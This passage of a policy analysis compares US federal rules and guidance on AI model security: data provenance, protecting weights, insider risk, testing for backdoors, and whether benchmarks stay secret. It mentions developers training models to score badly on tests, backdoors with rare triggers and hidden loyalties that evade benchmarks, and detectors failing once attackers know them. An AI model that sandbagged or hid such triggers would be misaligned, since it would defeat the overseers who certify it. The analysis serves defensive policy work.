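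SAFE-AI includes similar questions about the chain of custody for data and models. NIST has listed provenance as a control it may include in its overlay but has not yet drafted the text. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon's framework to cover data poisoning and includes the data used to develop a system in its definition of the technology to protect. The Pentagon could therefore require developers to provide a record of the data's origin, though Congress did not specify one.

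### Who can reach the weights

Section 1513 explicitly covers model weights. The framework must address theft, tampering and supply chain risks, and its strictest requirements must give protection similar to what national security systems get. This goes well beyond FedRAMP's indicators, which never mention weights. But Congress also told the secretary to balance security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, so the final rules could be much milder than the list of risks suggests.

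The section names insider risks "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense". Microsoft's engineers in China were not part of that workforce, and neither are most people who maintain a commercial cloud. The Pentagon's contract rules will apply to companies that host AI and could still cover these workers, but only if the Pentagon writes requirements for the companies' staff.

NIST's outline is more practical about access. It suggests separate accounts for training systems, the software that answers users and the software that monitors the model, with each account limited to the files and computing power it needs. An intruder who took over the monitoring software would then not automatically be able to replace the weights. NIST also proposes extra barriers against copying the model out of the system, but commercial cloud users won't know how these would apply to them until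 the overlay on language models comes out.

Kressel and colleagues also say that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must treat the model itself as sensitive. An agency that trained a model on Secret files would then have to guard every copy of the new weights the same way it guards the files.

Executive Order 14409 requires that when a developer lends the government an unreleased model, the arrangement include appropriate protection against cyberattacks and insiders. The developer is then trusting the government not to leak the weights, the reverse of the usual concern about a classified cloud.

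### Hidden behaviour and new versions

SAFE-AI shows that rules about files are much easier to write than rules about behaviour. Its sample answer to an assessor's question about detecting tampering with model weights mentions hashes, but its sample answer about monitoring for backdoors added while adapting an existing model has only a blank for "[methods]". For poisoned data, Kressel and colleagues suggest comparing the model's answers with correct ones prepared by people. This could reveal a general decline in quality, but the test questions would seldom contain a rare trigger.

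The Pentagon has more power to fill that gap. Section 1512 requires standards for testing and auditing AI systems to protect their integrity against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The department could read this as requiring it to search each model for backdoors, or it could rely on hash checks and routine testing. Its policy will therefore determine whether the law adds anything on hidden behaviour.

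Executive Order 14409 adds very little on integrity. Its benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking, and a model with a hidden loyalty could score the same as one without. Officials might use the early-access period to look for hidden behaviour, but the order contains no instruction to do so. This fits the order's purpose, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as hardening federal infrastructure and working with companies on AI security.

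The advice on new versions is better. NIST's outline recommends scanning for vulnerabilities when a system is deployed, after significant changes to the model, and at regular intervals. It also recommends studying how a change affects the model's behaviour, since even a minor settings change can matter. NSA and its partners call for new checks whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, and SAFE-AI calls for a review of an outside developer's changes before they reach the live system. FedRAMP, by contrast, may let a company notify customers up to two weeks after adding a new model.

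The table compares the demands. "Required" means Congress or the president has ordered an agency to act, even if companies have no duty yet.

| Demand | Required | Recommended | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of training data's origin | No record specified, but Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to address data poisoning | Joint guidance: signed records and developers' certificates. SAFE-AI: chain of custody. NIST: control listed but not drafted | Order 14409 |
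| Protection of weights | Section 1512: tampering and copying. Section 1513: tampering and theft. Order 14409: only for models lent before release | SAFE-AI: access limits, hashes and marking. NIST: limited accounts and barriers to copying | Joint guidance, which concerns data |
| Protection against insiders | Section 1513: the Pentagon's workforce. Order 14409: only for models lent before release | SAFE-AI: divided duties and logs. Joint guidance: signed changes to data. NIST: limited accounts | Section 1512 does not name insiders |
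| Tests for hidden behaviour | Not by name, but Section 1512 requires testing standards for integrity | SAFE-AI: asks about backdoors without naming a method. Joint guidance: adversarial testing in general. NIST: monitoring for attempts to poison the model | Section 1513 and Order 14409 |
| Re-testing after updates | Not by name. Section 1512: security throughout a system's life. Section 1513: continuous monitoring | NIST: scans after significant changes. Joint guidance: checks when new data enters. SAFE-AI: review before use | Order 14409 |

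### Why behaviour is harder to standardise than settings

An assessor checking a configuration knows in advance what it should be. For example, administrators should need a second login step, and a file's hash should match the approved one. Each check has a yes-or-no answer, so two competent assessors should reach the same result, which remains correct until somebody changes the setting or the file.

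Nobody can write down the right answer to every prompt. As Kressel and colleagues point out, AI systems also often behave unpredictably, so the same prompt may get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Testers can therefore only sample the answers and choose a pass mark.

Suppose an agency sends a model 100 prompts and approves it if no more than five answers are bad. A model that gives bad answers 5% of the time would pass about 62% of such tests. If two assessors used separate samples, they would disagree about this model almost half the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.47), even if neither made a mistake. A larger sample would help distinguish a model with a 4% failure rate from one with 6%. The agency would still have to decide which prompts to include, and whether one disastrous answer matters more than five trivial ones.

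How a model should behave also depends on its job. Reluctance to discuss weapons would be a serious fault in a targeting assistant but probably welcome in a pensions chatbot. NIST therefore expects each organisation to define its own quality measures and to deploy only models that meet them. This is sensible, but one agency could approve a model that another rejects while both follow the same rule.

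Hidden behaviour makes standardisation harder still, because a model can score perfectly on ordinary prompts and still misbehave when a prompt contains a rare trigger. A standard could require a backdoor detector, but published detectors work well only on some models and some kinds of backdoor. If the standard named a single detector, attackers would know which one to evade.

Officials could more easily standardise the testing procedure by specifying how many prompts testers use, who writes them, and which changes to a model require a new test. Testers could record the hash of the weights they tested, so that nobody could reuse the result for a different version. They could also plant backdoors in similar models and report how many their detector found. An assessor could check that testers had followed these steps almost as easily as checking a login setting, although a model that passed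 might still have a backdoor.

### Secret and public tests

Executive Order 14409 makes the benchmark classified and has the NSA director decide which models cross its threshold. It also doesn't require agencies to publish the voluntary scheme. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI.

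There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score well without improving it, or to score badly to avoid having it labelled highly capable. A realistic hacking test might also contain unpublished ways of breaking into real software. Secrecy can matter even more when testers look for backdoors. Khilar's detector for very small models, for example, stopped working once the attacker knew the method.

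The case for publishing the benchmark is that outsiders can't judge the quality of a secret test. The benchmark might measure the wrong skills, or officials might set its threshold in the wrong place, and independent researchers couldn't point this out. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether officials had treated every developer alike. That is a reasonable worry after a federal judge found that the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The order allows officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the companies under test may know more about the benchmark than its potential critics.

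In Section 1513, Congress also requires the Pentagon's framework to secure the software used to evaluate an AI system's trustworthiness. An insider who could alter that software might get a doctored model approved without changing the approval rules. But officials can protect a test from alteration without hiding how it works, just as they can publish a signed document.

The two sides mostly care about different parts of a test. Officials have a strong case for hiding the exact prompts and the details of a backdoor detector, but a much weaker one for hiding what a test measures, how many prompts it uses, its pass mark, or how often it misses backdoors that testers planted. IARPA hid the test models in its TrojAI programme but published the results. The agencies could publish similar information about the NSA's benchmark and let independent reviewers with security clearances examine the rest.
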